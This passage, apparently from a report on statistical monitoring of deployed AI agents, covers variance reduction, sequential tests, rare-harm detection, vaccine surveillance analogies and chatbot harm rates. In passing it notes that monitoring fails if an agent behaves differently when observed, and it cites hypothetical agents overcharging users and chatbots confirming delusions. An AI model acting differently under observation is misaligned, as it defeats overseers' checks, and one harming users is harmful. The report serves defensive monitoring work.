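The three-day figure depends on a good forecast, which the simulation assumed. Pankratev built the forecast by adding random noise to the outcome each observation would have had under the old system, so that the forecast explained half of the variation between observations. With a forecast that explained only 15%, the standard error fell by 15% instead of 50%. The simulated effect, 0.02 standard deviations, was also 40 times as large as the shopping agent's. Adjustment also does not remove interference, in which the new system in one region affects outcomes in another.

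### Outcomes with little useful history

New users have no record to adjust for, and CUPED cannot adjust for earlier values of an outcome that the company has just begun to measure. Cross-fitting helps a little with new outcomes because the model can learn from the experiment's own data which other facts predict them, but some such facts must be available. If a new AI product attracts mostly new customers, the company's tests will be least sensitive early on, when it has the least knowledge of what the product does.

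Data on past behaviour also does little to reduce noise when the behaviour does not persist. In Pankratev's simulation, CUPED lowered the standard error by 38% when the correlation between one hour's outcome and the next was 0.9, but by only 3% when it was zero. One-off outcomes, such as whether a person falls for a particular scam, resemble the zero-correlation case.

Adjusting for earlier data reduces noise very little when the outcome is rare, even if the data predict it fairly well. Suppose that one person in 1,000 suffers some harm in a given month, and that earlier records identify a tenth of the population whose risk is five in 1,000, about nine times everyone else's. Nearly everyone in the high-risk group still avoids the harm, so the records explain less than 0.2% of the variance. Adjusting for them would lower the minimum detectable effect (MDE) by less than 0.1%.

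### Variables the agent can change

Data collected during the experiment often predict the outcome far better than old records do. For example, what someone put in their basket this month is a good predictor of what they spent this month. But the agent may have influenced the basket too, and adjusting for a variable on the path from the agent to the harm removes some of the harm from the estimate.

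Suppose a best-seller costs $5 more than a matching product, and the agent causes its 5-cent loss by choosing best-sellers one percentage point more often than its users would have. An analyst who adjusts for whether each purchase was a best-seller compares best-sellers with best-sellers and other products with other products. Within each kind, the agent's users pay the same as everyone else, so the loss disappears from the estimate. Lin and Crespo give the general formula for this bias as −γΔ, where γ is the weight the adjustment places on the variable and Δ is the amount by which the treatment changes the variable's average. Here γ is $5 and Δ is 0.01, so the bias is −5 cents, which cancels the loss.

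A linear adjustment is still safe if the treatment does not change a variable's average, because Δ in the formula is then zero. Lin and Crespo relied on this in 29 experiments at Etsy, an online marketplace, where the outcome was whether visitors bought something. They screened variables recorded during the experiments and kept 23 that appeared balanced between the groups. Adding these to an adjustment that already used 117 variables from before the experiments reduced the variance substantially further.

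They caution that a variable can pass such a screen because the test was too weak to detect a difference, and they advise using knowledge of the product as well. If half of all purchases are best-sellers, a 40,000-person test would miss the agent's one-percentage-point shift in best-sellers about half the time. A screen using all 10 million users would almost certainly catch it. The company would then learn about the shift well before it could detect the 5-cent change in spending, but only if it had recorded which purchases were best-sellers.

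The exception is also less useful for an AI agent than for a website. Lin and Crespo argue that changes to buttons or rankings often don't change browsing habits, so variables such as the number of products viewed can be safe. But a shopping agent does the browsing itself, so its choices may affect almost everything recorded after a person starts using it. The safest variables are those recorded before the lottery.

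### The gain for the shopping agent

A ρ of 0.7 seems realistic for the shopping agent, perhaps slightly generous. It matches the result at Bing and is close to what a year of history gives in the example where half the variance comes from lasting habits. The table shows a one-month experiment on all 10 million users, in which half don't have the agent.

| Variance removed | MDE per person | Undetected total per month | Chance of detecting the 5-cent loss |
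|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 cents | $1.8 million | 12% |
| 49% (ρ = 0.7) | 13 cents | $1.3 million | 20% |
| 73% (as at Facebook) | 9 cents | $0.9 million | 33% |
| 92% | 5 cents | $0.5 million | 80% |

With a ρ of 0.7, the number of people needed to detect the loss in a month falls from 126 million to 64 million, still more than six times as many as the agent has. Adjustment only multiplies the undetected total by a constant, so the total still grows with the square root of the number of users. For the service with a billion users and Lewis and Rao's SD of $75, adjustment would reduce the undetected total from about $13 million a fortnight to $9.5 million.

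Adjustment helps more when the company can also run the experiment for longer. If half of the variance comes from lasting habits, averaging over many months removes only the one-off half, so without adjustment the MDE cannot fall below about 12.5 cents however long the experiment runs. Adjusting for a year of earlier spending would bring the MDE down to 5 cents in an experiment of about 12 months. This would require people's habits to stay the same for both years and the company to withhold the agent from 5 million people during the second.

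## Continuous monitoring and the harm done before an alarm

A year-long experiment might detect the shopping agent's 5-cent loss, but no company would want to wait a year before looking at the results. If the loss were $5, the company should withdraw the agent within days. The simplest plan, repeating an ordinary test every day and stopping at the first alarm, produces far too many false alarms.

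### Repeated checks of an ordinary test

An ordinary test has a 5% false alarm rate only if analysts check the data once, at a sample size they chose in advance. Each further check adds another chance that random variation will push the difference past the threshold. If the agent is harmless and analysts check at ten evenly spaced points, the probability of at least one false alarm is 19%. With 100 checks it is 37%, and if they keep checking indefinitely, a false alarm is certain.

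Statisticians have warned since the 1940s against checking whether results are significant before deciding whether to collect more data, but the practice is still common, according to Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. They cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted doing it.

Software developers at the streaming company Netflix did the same, as Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*. To measure the effect on false alarms, the researchers simulated 100 comparisons of two identical groups and ran a test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. Two standard tests, each with a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 comparisons. A test designed for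 continuous checking raised none.

One remedy is to fix the number of checks in advance and make the early thresholds stricter. In *Let Them Peek*, Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) applied a design of this kind to about 2,000 experiments at Meta, with daily checks from the fifth day. The average experiment took 8 days instead of the usual 14. Part of this reduction came from abandoning new features early when they looked unlikely to prove an improvement. A company that monitors a released agent for harm cannot shorten its test that way, because it has to keep monitoring for as long as people use the agent, and so it needs a test with no end date.

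### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

The statistician Abraham Wald developed such tests in the 1940s. His method compares two hypotheses, for example that the agent is harmless and that it does harm of a stated size. After each observation, the analyst calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data so far if the agent does that harm, divided by the probability of the same data if it is harmless.

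Suppose the company pairs each user of the agent with a randomly chosen member of the control group and records which of the two spent more. If the agent is harmless, its user spends more in half of the pairs. Suppose a badly faulty agent would raise this to 65%. Each pair in which the agent's user spent more multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.65/0.50, or 1.3, and each other pair multiplies it by 0.35/0.50, or 0.7. If the agent's user spent more in eight of the first ten pairs, the ratio is 4.0. Wald's test stops with an alarm if the ratio rises to an upper limit, and clears the agent if it falls to a lower one. For a false alarm rate of 1% and a 20% chance of missing the harm, the limits are about 80 and 0.2.

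The likelihood ratio also equals the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets all of it on every pair. The gambler's money grows by 30% when the agent's user spent more and shrinks by 30% otherwise. If the agent is harmless, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the gambler's expected wealth remains $1 whenever they decide to stop.

Suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching $100. Their wealth can never be negative, so if they reached $100 more than 1% of the time, their expected wealth would exceed the $1 they started with, which is impossible when the bets are fair. In general, the chance that wealth starting at 1 ever reaches c through fair bets is at most 1/c (Ville's inequality). A company that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α therefore has a false alarm rate of at most α, even if it checks after every pair forever.

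An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is never negative and, if the agent is harmless, has an expected value of at most 1 no matter when the analyst stops. The bets can also allow for a range of acceptable behaviour. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, describe a simulated agent that should move in the direction it intends between 65% and 85% of the time. A bet that pays $1.10 per dollar when it does and 40 cents when it does not has an expected payoff of at most 99.5 cents anywhere in that range. If wind raises the true rate to 95%, the expected payoff is $1.065 and the gambler's wealth tends to grow.

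The gambler must choose what size of harm to bet on, and a poor choice can prevent detection. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that wealth tends to shrink when the truth is closer to "no harm" than to the harm the gambler bet on. A monitor that bets on a 20-cent loss will therefore probably never detect a 5-cent one. The usual solution is to split the starting dollar among many sizes. With ten sizes, the stake on the right one starts at 10 cents and may need to grow a thousandfold instead of a hundredfold, which takes about 50% longer.

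A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimates. The guarantee of an ordinary 95% confidence interval holds only if the analyst calculates it once. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, and 95% of the time every interval in the series contains the true effect. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. By the formulas that Lindon and colleagues give for a whole distribution of outcomes, the sequential range at 10,000 observations is about twice as wide as the ordinary one, and matching the ordinary precision takes roughly four times as much data. But the company can stop when the interval excludes zero or when it lies entirely below the largest harm the company would accept.

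### Software releases at Netflix

Netflix uses confidence sequences when it updates its app. In a canary test, the company gives the new version to a small random group of users while a control group keeps the old one. Lindon and colleagues describe two tests in which the new version was faulty.

In one case at Netflix, a new version increased the delay between pressing play and the start of a video. The sequential test, with a false alarm rate of 1%, raised an alarm after about 65 seconds. At 100 seconds, the interval estimate for the increase in the median delay was 11 to 255 milliseconds. In another case, a bug stopped some devices from playing videos at all, and the test raised an alarm after 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier method, which waited for a fixed amount of data, would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases.

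Netflix compares the whole distribution of delays instead of the average because an update can lengthen the longest delays without changing the average, and users with slow connections are the most likely to cancel. Statistical adjustment of the kind used to reduce variance may speed up detection further. It shortened the time to an alarm on data from a streaming canary test in *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022).

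These results show that sequential tests can work in a large commercial service, but Netflix had two advantages that the shopping agent's company lacks. Viewers press play so often that data arrive within seconds, and a bug that stops videos from playing has a large effect.

### Detection delay

The betting argument also gives the time to an alarm. Suppose the harm shifts each observation by ε SDs, that the observations are independent and follow a bell curve, and that the gambler bets on the correct ε. An observation of x SDs then adds εx − ε²/2 to the logarithm of the gambler's wealth. If the harm is real, x averages ε, so the logarithm grows by ε²/2 per observation. The alarm comes when it reaches ln(1/α), and therefore

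average detection delay ≈ 2 ln(1/α)/ε² observations

Each observation carries ε SDs of harm, so

harm before the alarm ≈ 2 ln(1/α)/ε SDs

Polson and colleagues prove a general version for other kinds of data, in which the delay is ln(1/α) divided by the average growth in the logarithm of wealth per observation. They checked it with 200,000 simulations of the choice between 50% and 65%. For an alarm at a wealth of 100, the formula gives a delay of 101 observations, and the simulations averaged 103.5. Individual delays varied widely, with a standard deviation of 66.

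With a false alarm rate of 1%, the formulas give:

| Harm per observation | The same if the SD is $100 | Average delay (observations) | Harm before the alarm | The same if the SD is $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | $10 | 921 | 92 SDs | $9,200 |
| 0.01 SD | $1 | 92,000 | 921 SDs | $92,000 |
| 0.001 SD | 10 cents | 9.2 million | 9,210 SDs | $920,000 |
| 0.0005 SD | 5 cents | 37 million | 18,400 SDs | $1.8 million |

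When each decision does less harm, the total harm before the alarm is larger. A harm one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many observations to detect, so the total is ten times as large. An agent that overcharges by $10 costs its users $9,200 before the company notices, while one that overcharges by 5 cents costs them $1.8 million.

The last row describes the shopping agent under favourable conditions. Suppose that half of the variance in spending comes from lasting habits, as in the earlier example, and that the company can remove all of that half. The difference between one agent user and one control user then has an SD of $100 a month. With 5 million people in each group, 37 million comparisons take a little over seven months.

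That design withholds the agent from half of the users. If the company instead gives the agent to 99% of users and keeps 1% as a control group, most of the noise in the comparison comes from the small control group. The average delay before an alarm is then about 15 years, by which time the users would have lost $92 million.

Both figures assume the harm begins when the monitoring does, but it may begin with a later upgrade. While the agent is harmless, a gambler who keeps betting on harm usually loses money. After 37 million harmless comparisons, their typical wealth is 1 cent, and if the harm began then, the delay would be twice as long. The standard remedy is to reset the wealth to $1 whenever it falls below that.

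A gambler who gets unlimited fresh starts will eventually reach any target by luck, so the company can no longer limit the chance of ever having a false alarm, only how often false alarms occur. When the false alarm rate is low, the detection delay keeps the same form. This is a classical result, which *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies to monitoring AI agents in finance.

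A monitoring rule can have a long average time between false alarms and still often raise one early. A rule that raises a false alarm on the first day half of the time, and otherwise waits 2,000 days, averages about 1,000 days. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that a class of methods called e-detectors avoids this problem. If an e-detector's threshold guarantees an average of at least 1,000 days, the chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days is at most 30/1,000, or 3%.

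### The worst case over a long period

Harm that is small enough never sets off the alarm, but it also does little damage in a limited time. The worst case lies in between. Over T observations, a harm of ε SDs costs at most εT in total, and an alarm limits it to about 2 ln(1/α)/ε on average. The smaller of these two amounts is largest when they are equal, at ε = √(2 ln(1/α)/T), so

worst-case harm ≈ √(2 ln(1/α) × T) SDs

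With a false alarm rate of 1%, this is about 3√T. For the shopping agent, with 5 million comparisons a month and half of its users in the control group, the worst loss over a year is 3.9 cents per person per month, or $2.4 million in total. Over ten years, the total rises to $7.4 million, but the average falls to 1.2 cents per person per month.

Christiano's target for low-stakes settings also grows with √T, but it depends on different assumptions. He assumes that the system keeps learning from its own decisions and has an accurate objective to train on. The monitoring result requires no theory of how the system learns, but it covers only harm that appears in the measured outcome. It also requires the harm to stay constant, the company to bet on roughly the right size of harm, and someone to fix the agent as soon as the alarm sounds. The argument fails if the agent behaves differently when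 it is observed.

Frequent upgrades are a more ordinary problem. If the company releases a new version every month and restarts the test each time, the worst-case loss for each version is 13.6 cents per person, or about $680,000 in total. Over a year this comes to $8.1 million instead of $2.4 million, because the total grows in proportion to time rather than to its square root. The company can avoid part of this loss by carrying the gambler's wealth over from one version to the next, which Polson and colleagues show is valid. An alarm then means that at least one version was harmful, but it does not identify which.

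Delays after the alarm add to the harm. Perini and colleagues report that experimenters often wait for more data before acting on an early result, and they recommend that software carry out the decision automatically. For the shopping agent, each month of delay costs $250,000 while half of the users have the agent.

### False alarms across many metrics

A company does not know in advance where harm will appear, so it has reason to watch many outcomes. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, proves that no test can detect a change that leaves the distribution of its chosen measure the same. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that existing monitors of generative AI, which track a measure chosen beforehand, may have little or no power to detect changes that take another form.

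With 500 independent metrics, each at a false alarm rate of 1%, a harmless agent sets off at least one alarm 99% of the time. The company cannot validly test the agent by giving each metric its own gambler and following whichever is richest. Polson and colleagues illustrate the problem with two gamblers, one who stakes everything on heads and another who stakes everything on tails. After one toss of a fair coin, the richer gambler has always doubled their money.

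The simplest valid method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the false alarm rate by the number of metrics. Each of the 500 gamblers must then turn $1 into $50,000 instead of $100. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the target, it grows only 2.3-fold. For the shopping agent's 5-cent loss, the delay in the favourable case rises from 7 months to 17, and the loss before the alarm rises from $1.8 million to $4.3 million. Song notes that the correction can be stricter than necessary because it does not account for many metrics moving together.

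Monitoring more metrics slows detection only moderately compared with looking for smaller effects. Watching 500 metrics instead of one delays detection about as much as shrinking the harm from 5 cents to 3.3 cents.

A company might also accept some false alarms if it can investigate them. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) studies the false discovery proportion, the share of current alarms that are false. If 20 metrics show alarms and two are false, the proportion is 10%, which may be tolerable.

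How many false alarms are acceptable depends partly on how people respond to them. In *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*, KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026) describe a system that checks every change to Meta's software as it spreads across thousands of services. They found that false alarms were the system's biggest drawback. Engineers stopped investigating checks that often fired for no reason, and some tried to have them deleted. If nobody acts on an alarm, the detection delay is effectively unlimited.

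Meta responded by measuring how often each check was wrong and letting engineers test changes on 30 days of past data. In a year, the false positive rate across all services fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. The lower rate alone does not show that monitoring improved. A check so loose that it never fires has no false positives, but, as KL and colleagues point out, it also catches nothing.

### When real data break the assumptions

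Ville's inequality protects against false alarms only if every bet is fair when nothing is wrong. Real data often violate this condition, most simply because the same people appear repeatedly. In the earlier example, where the correlation between months was 0.5, twelve months of one person's spending count as only 1.8 independent months. An analyst who treated them as twelve independent months would set the threshold far too low, and a single check at the end of the year would raise a false alarm 44% of the time instead of 5%.

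Perini and colleagues found the same problem in daily data at Meta. They corrected it by estimating the correlations between days from A/A tests, in which both groups get the same product. Over t days, the effective number of independent days is t² divided by the sum of the correlations between all pairs of days, including each day's correlation of 1 with itself. When they based thresholds on this number, the false alarm rate in real experiments was consistent with the intended 10%.

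*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) reports the complete failure of a more complicated system, in which betting monitors supervised software that continually corrected AI forecasts on data including weather, traffic and electricity use. Each monitor bet against the assumption that recent forecast errors were exchangeable, meaning that their order carried no information. An alarm signaled that conditions had changed and that the software should adapt faster.

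Han and Qu ran three versions of the system on five datasets, with three forecasting models and three random seeds, making 135 runs on data they had not corrupted. If the assumption had held, at most about 7 runs should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did, between 18 and 1,340 times each. The betting code was not at fault, since it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on exchangeable artificial data. But the whole system raised alarms in 60 of 60 runs on artificial data with no change in conditions, so the software's own corrections were enough to make the errors depend on one another.

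The alarms were correct in the sense that the errors were not exchangeable, but they were useless as a sign of trouble, and acting on them did damage. During one disturbance in the weather data, responding to repeated alarms raised one forecasting model's error to 12 times its level without the monitor. With the other two models, the forecasts became so inaccurate that all six runs had to stop.

Han and Qu tried several repairs:

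- They replaced the monitors with e-detectors, which still raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold they tested.
- They delayed the feedback to the software by 96 time steps. This prevented the breakdowns in the weather data, but the final error was still higher than without the monitor.
- They turned off the response to alarms and kept only a rule that limits the influence of extreme observations. The rule made the system much less sensitive to isolated errors in the data, although the alarms continued.
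- They replaced the monitor with a fixed cutoff for extreme observations. This also worked well against isolated errors, but with one forecasting model it made the error on the uncorrupted weather data 9.5 times larger.

None of these made the alarms informative. The useful part of the system was the rule for extreme observations, which does not depend on any guarantee about false alarms.

The shopping agent's company is in a better position because it has a randomised control group. A holiday or a price rise affects both groups, so much of the change cancels out when the company compares them. KL and colleagues likewise found that comparing updated machines with unchanged ones accounted for daily and weekly swings that would have set off alarms under fixed limits. The comparison still has to allow for persistent habits.

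Han and Qu recommend that anyone relying on such a monitor count its alarms on data where nothing is wrong. The company could do this by randomly splitting its control group, which does not have the agent, into two halves and running the monitor on the difference between them. It would need many such trials, since even 60 independent trials without an alarm would be compatible with a false alarm rate of almost 5%.

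## Rare harms and harms concentrated on a few people

The fault in the shopping agent costs each of its 10 million users 5 cents a month, or $500,000 in total. Suppose a different fault made the agent sign some users up for subscriptions they did not want, so that one user in 10,000 lost $500 a month and the rest lost nothing. The total and the average would be the same, but 1,000 people would bear the whole loss.

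In a one-month experiment on all 10 million users, a test of average spending has about a 12% chance of raising an alarm for either fault. Both faults change average spending by 5 cents, and the $500 losses raise the SD of spending only from $100 to $100.12. Yet losing $500 a month can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

Counting people with unusually high spending can work much better. If ordinary spending follows a bell curve, about 158 of the 5 million people in the control group spend more than $600 a month, which is four SDs above the average of $200. The agent's users would include about 420 more, because that many of the 500 victims would spend over $600, and the difference would be easy to detect. But real spending has a longer tail than a bell curve. If 1% of people spend more than $600 in an ordinary month, the control group contains 50,000 of them, and an extra 420 is only 1.3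 standard errors.

### No events among n people

Some harms, such as an agent emptying a user's bank account, are so distinctive that a company can count them without a control group. Suppose the company tests the agent on n people and this happens to none of them. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a test on n people finds no cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

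If a test on n people finds no cases of a harm, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate at about 3/n. If no accounts are emptied in a test on 20,000 people, the rate could still be as high as one in 6,700, or about 1,500 emptied accounts among 10 million users. The rule assumes that the company notices every event and that the people in the test resemble later users. If early testers are more careful with money than later users, the eventual rate could be higher than 3/n.

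### Rare events that also happen without the AI

Most serious harms, such as fraud, illness and job loss, also happen to people who have never used the AI system. The company then has to detect a rise above a base rate. The SD of a yes-or-no outcome with rate p is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.01 when p is one in 10,000. A 10% rise adds one case per 100,000 people, so the sample size formula gives

n ≈ 15.7 × (0.01/0.00001)² = 15.7 million people per group

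| Base rate | People per group to detect a 10% rise |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 155,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15.7 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 157 million |

In every row the control group has about 1,600 events. The precision of the test depends on the number of events, so adding millions of people to whom nothing happens helps very little. Larger effects can be detected with far fewer people. Detecting a doubling in the rate of harm from one in 10,000 takes about 235,000 people per group, with 24 events in the control group and 47 in the other.

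If the base rate is one in 10,000 per month, a 10% rise would harm 100 extra people a month once all 10 million users had the shopping agent. With all its users in the experiment, the company would need a little over three months to detect that rise. Running the test longer helps more here than it does for spending, provided the events do not keep happening to the same people.

### Splitting the data by age, country or language

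A company that suspects a concentrated harm can test groups of users separately. Each group has fewer people, so its minimum detectable effect (MDE) is larger. Dividing the users into k equal groups multiplies each group's MDE by √k.

| Users examined | Number | MDE per month |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 million | $0.18 |
| One of five equal age groups | 2 million | $0.40 |
| One of 20 equal countries | 500,000 | $0.79 |
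| Speakers of a language used by 1% | 100,000 | $1.77 |
| One of five age groups within that language | 20,000 | $3.96 |

Testing many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 100 equal groups and a Bonferroni correction, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 3.48 standard errors, and the MDE for each group rises from $1.77 to $2.73.

Splitting the data can help when the harm is concentrated in one group, but if everyone loses 5 cents, it makes the loss even harder to find. Suppose the agent misreads prices in a language that 1% of its users speak, costing each of them $5 a month. The average loss across all users is still 5 cents, which the overall test has a 12% chance of detecting. Among speakers of that language, the loss is nearly eight standard errors, so a separate test would almost certainly detect it, even with the correction for 100 groups.

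The analyst has to split the data by a trait that distinguishes the people harmed, though. People with unwanted subscriptions might be scattered across every age group, country and language.

### The detection boundary for scattered victims

Statisticians have worked out how large a harm must be before any test can find it among scattered victims. In their model, each of n people has a score that measures, in SDs, how far their outcome is from what the analyst expected. Unaffected people's scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 with an SD of 1, and affected people's scores follow the same curve shifted up by μ. The analyst only wants to know whether anyone is affected, and does not know who or how many might be, or the size of μ.

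The theory writes the fraction affected as n^(−β) and the shift as μ = √(2r ln n). A larger β means fewer victims, and a larger r means more harm to each. The detection boundary is

r = β − 1/2, if 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4

r = (1 − √(1 − β))², if 3/4 < β < 1

As n grows, the best test's chances of a false alarm and of a miss both fall to zero if r is above the boundary, but even the best test becomes no better than guessing if r is below it. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) credits this result to Yuri Ingster and, independently, to Jiashun Jin.

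If 250 people in a population of a million are harmed, β is 0.60 and r on the detection boundary is 0.10, which corresponds to a harm μ of about 1.7 SDs per victim. Harm of that size moves the population average by only 0.0004 SD.

| Victims among 1 million people | Shift on the boundary | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.7 SDs | 0.0004 SD |
| 100 | 2.1 SDs | 0.0002 SD |
| 32 | 2.6 SDs | 0.00008 SD |
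| 10 | 3.1 SDs | 0.00003 SD |

The average of a million scores has a standard error of 0.001 SD. For an analyst to detect the harm from the average with 80% power, the score of each of the 250 victims would have to shift by about 11 SDs.

A method called higher criticism reaches the boundary without knowing how many victims there are or how badly they are affected. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea with a story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended Tukey's comparison from the 5% level to every level α up to some maximum:

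HC = the largest value of √n × (share of scores significant at α − α)/√(α(1 − α))

If nobody is affected, about 1% of scores should be significant at the 1% level, 0.1% at the 0.1% level, and so on. A surplus at any level raises the higher criticism (HC) statistic. Donoho and Jin also compared HC with checking only the most extreme score, as a Bonferroni correction does. In large samples, the simpler check is equally good when β is at least 3/4, which for a million people means about 32 victims or fewer. With between 32 and 1,000 victims, HC can detect smaller shifts.

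In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2015) simulated a million scores and shifted 1,000 of them by 2 standard deviations. Across 100 repetitions, the higher criticism values were well separated from those in simulations with no shifted scores.

The boundary describes what happens as n grows without limit, and even with a million people, a shift exactly on the boundary is practically invisible. In the example with 250 victims, the most informative cut-off is twice the shift, or 3.3 SDs. About 430 unaffected people exceed that cut-off by chance, give or take 21, and the victims add only 12. If the victims shift by 3 SDs instead, about 13 unaffected people exceed a cut-off of 4.2 SDs by chance, give or take 4, and the victims add 29. That surplus is obvious, although the average has moved by less than one standard error.

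The result also assumes that the analyst knows the exact distribution of the noise, including how often unaffected people have extreme scores. Donoho and Jin describe how this assumption can fail in genetic data. For one set of leukaemia data, they estimated the chance of an HC value as high as the one observed. The estimate was about 0.00005 when they assumed the noise followed a bell curve, but about 0.01, or 200 times as high, when they shuffled the real data to remove any true signal.

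Individual spending is far from normally distributed, so the shopping agent's company should not rely on a theoretical bell curve. It could compare the extremes of its two randomised groups, which requires no assumed distribution but adds noise from the control group. It could also apply higher criticism to the average results of thousands of small groups of users. These averages are closer to a bell curve, but they dilute the harm if each group contains only one or two victims.

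### Vaccine surveillance

Public health agencies have the most experience in looking for rare harms in very large populations. In the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention works with several health care organisations that update their records of vaccinations and medical visits every week. The Datalink commonly uses a statistical method called the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Researchers in South Korea recently used MaxSPRT for monthly safety checks on COVID-19 vaccines (*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*).

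Wald's original sequential test requires the analyst to choose one alternative in advance, such as a doubled risk. MaxSPRT uses whichever increase best fits the data. For a count of medical events, each check has four steps:

1. Count the cases c that occurred within a set period after vaccination, and calculate the number e that background rates would predict.
2. Estimate the relative risk as c/e. If it is 1 or less, the score is zero.
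3. Otherwise, calculate the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between that relative risk and no added risk, which is c × ln(c/e) − (c − e).
4. Declare a signal if the score exceeds a critical value.

*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that analysts compute the threshold for the likelihood ratio before surveillance begins, from the false alarm rate they want, the number of checks and the expected amount of data at each check. Ville's inequality does not supply this threshold because the analyst picks the relative risk after seeing the data, so the likelihood ratio is no longer the wealth of a gambler making fair bets.

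Rotavirus vaccines show what such surveillance can and cannot find. In 1998, American regulators licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Trials had hinted that the vaccine might cause intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it, but they were too small to show an increase. *Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that the risk was confirmed after 12 months of use, with a final estimate of one case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in 1999.

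Two replacements, RotaTeq and Rotarix, each went through a trial with more than 60,000 infants, about half of whom received the vaccine, and neither trial found a link. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* notes that these trials could not detect an added risk below one in 10,000, the same limit the rule of three gives for 30,000 vaccinated infants. Later studies in several countries found between one and six extra cases per 100,000 infants. Health authorities kept recommending the vaccines because the benefits were much larger.

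Finding those cases took years, and some countries missed them at first. Infants in the United States began receiving RotaTeq in 2006, but according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, Vaccine Safety Datalink studies of data up to May 2008 and February 2010 found no increase in intussusception. *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination* gives an American estimate of 1.2 times the normal risk in the week after the first dose, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 6.8. That interval includes the fourfold to sixfold increases that studies found elsewhere.

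The timing of the cases made such a small risk detectable. Suppose the background rate is one case per 100,000 infants per week and vaccination multiplies it by five for one week, which roughly matches the published figures. Among 30,000 vaccinated infants in a trial, the expected number of cases that week rises from 0.3 to 1.5, too small an increase to distinguish from chance. Among 200,000 infants, it rises from 2 to 10, and the typical MaxSPRT score is 8.1. If analysts instead counted cases over a whole year, they would see about 112 where they expected 104, and the score would be 0.3. For comparison, a single test with a 5% false alarm rate would need a score of about 1.4.

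AI systems seldom have such a narrow window. People use a chatbot for months, any harm may build up gradually, and medical records do not list when someone used it. A new version does have a release date, but if everyone receives it at once, researchers can mistake the effects of other changes around that date for effects of the new version.

Vaccine surveillance has a similar problem because it usually relies on data without random assignment. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial run of the American system on an older whooping cough vaccine that doctors believed caused more seizures than its replacement. The data appeared to show the opposite. The developers traced this to strong trends in recorded seizure rates, which most likely arose because clinics had become better at collecting data. Records can also change after analysts have used them, and according to *Robust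 Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, most sequential methods assume they do not.

### Rare harmful conversations with chatbots

AI companies have begun to publish counts of conversations that suggest serious harm or distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many weekly users show signs of a mental health emergency. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, meaning that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that do not reflect their own values.

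| Source | What the conversations suggest | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users |
| OpenAI | Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort beliefs, such as the AI confirming a delusion | 0.076% of conversations |
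| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that the user did adopt distorted beliefs | 0.048% of conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that the user took an action at odds with their values | 0.018% of conversations |

These small percentages amount to many people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. If the October 2025 rates still held, about 630,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35 million showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them each day would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

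With so much data, random error is tiny. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.048% figure runs from 0.045% to 0.052%. Classification errors are a much bigger concern, and the interval does not include them. Suppose the true rate of some emergency is 0.02%, and a detector catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags one in 2,000 other users. The measured rate would be 0.07%, and about three quarters of the flagged users would be false positives. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

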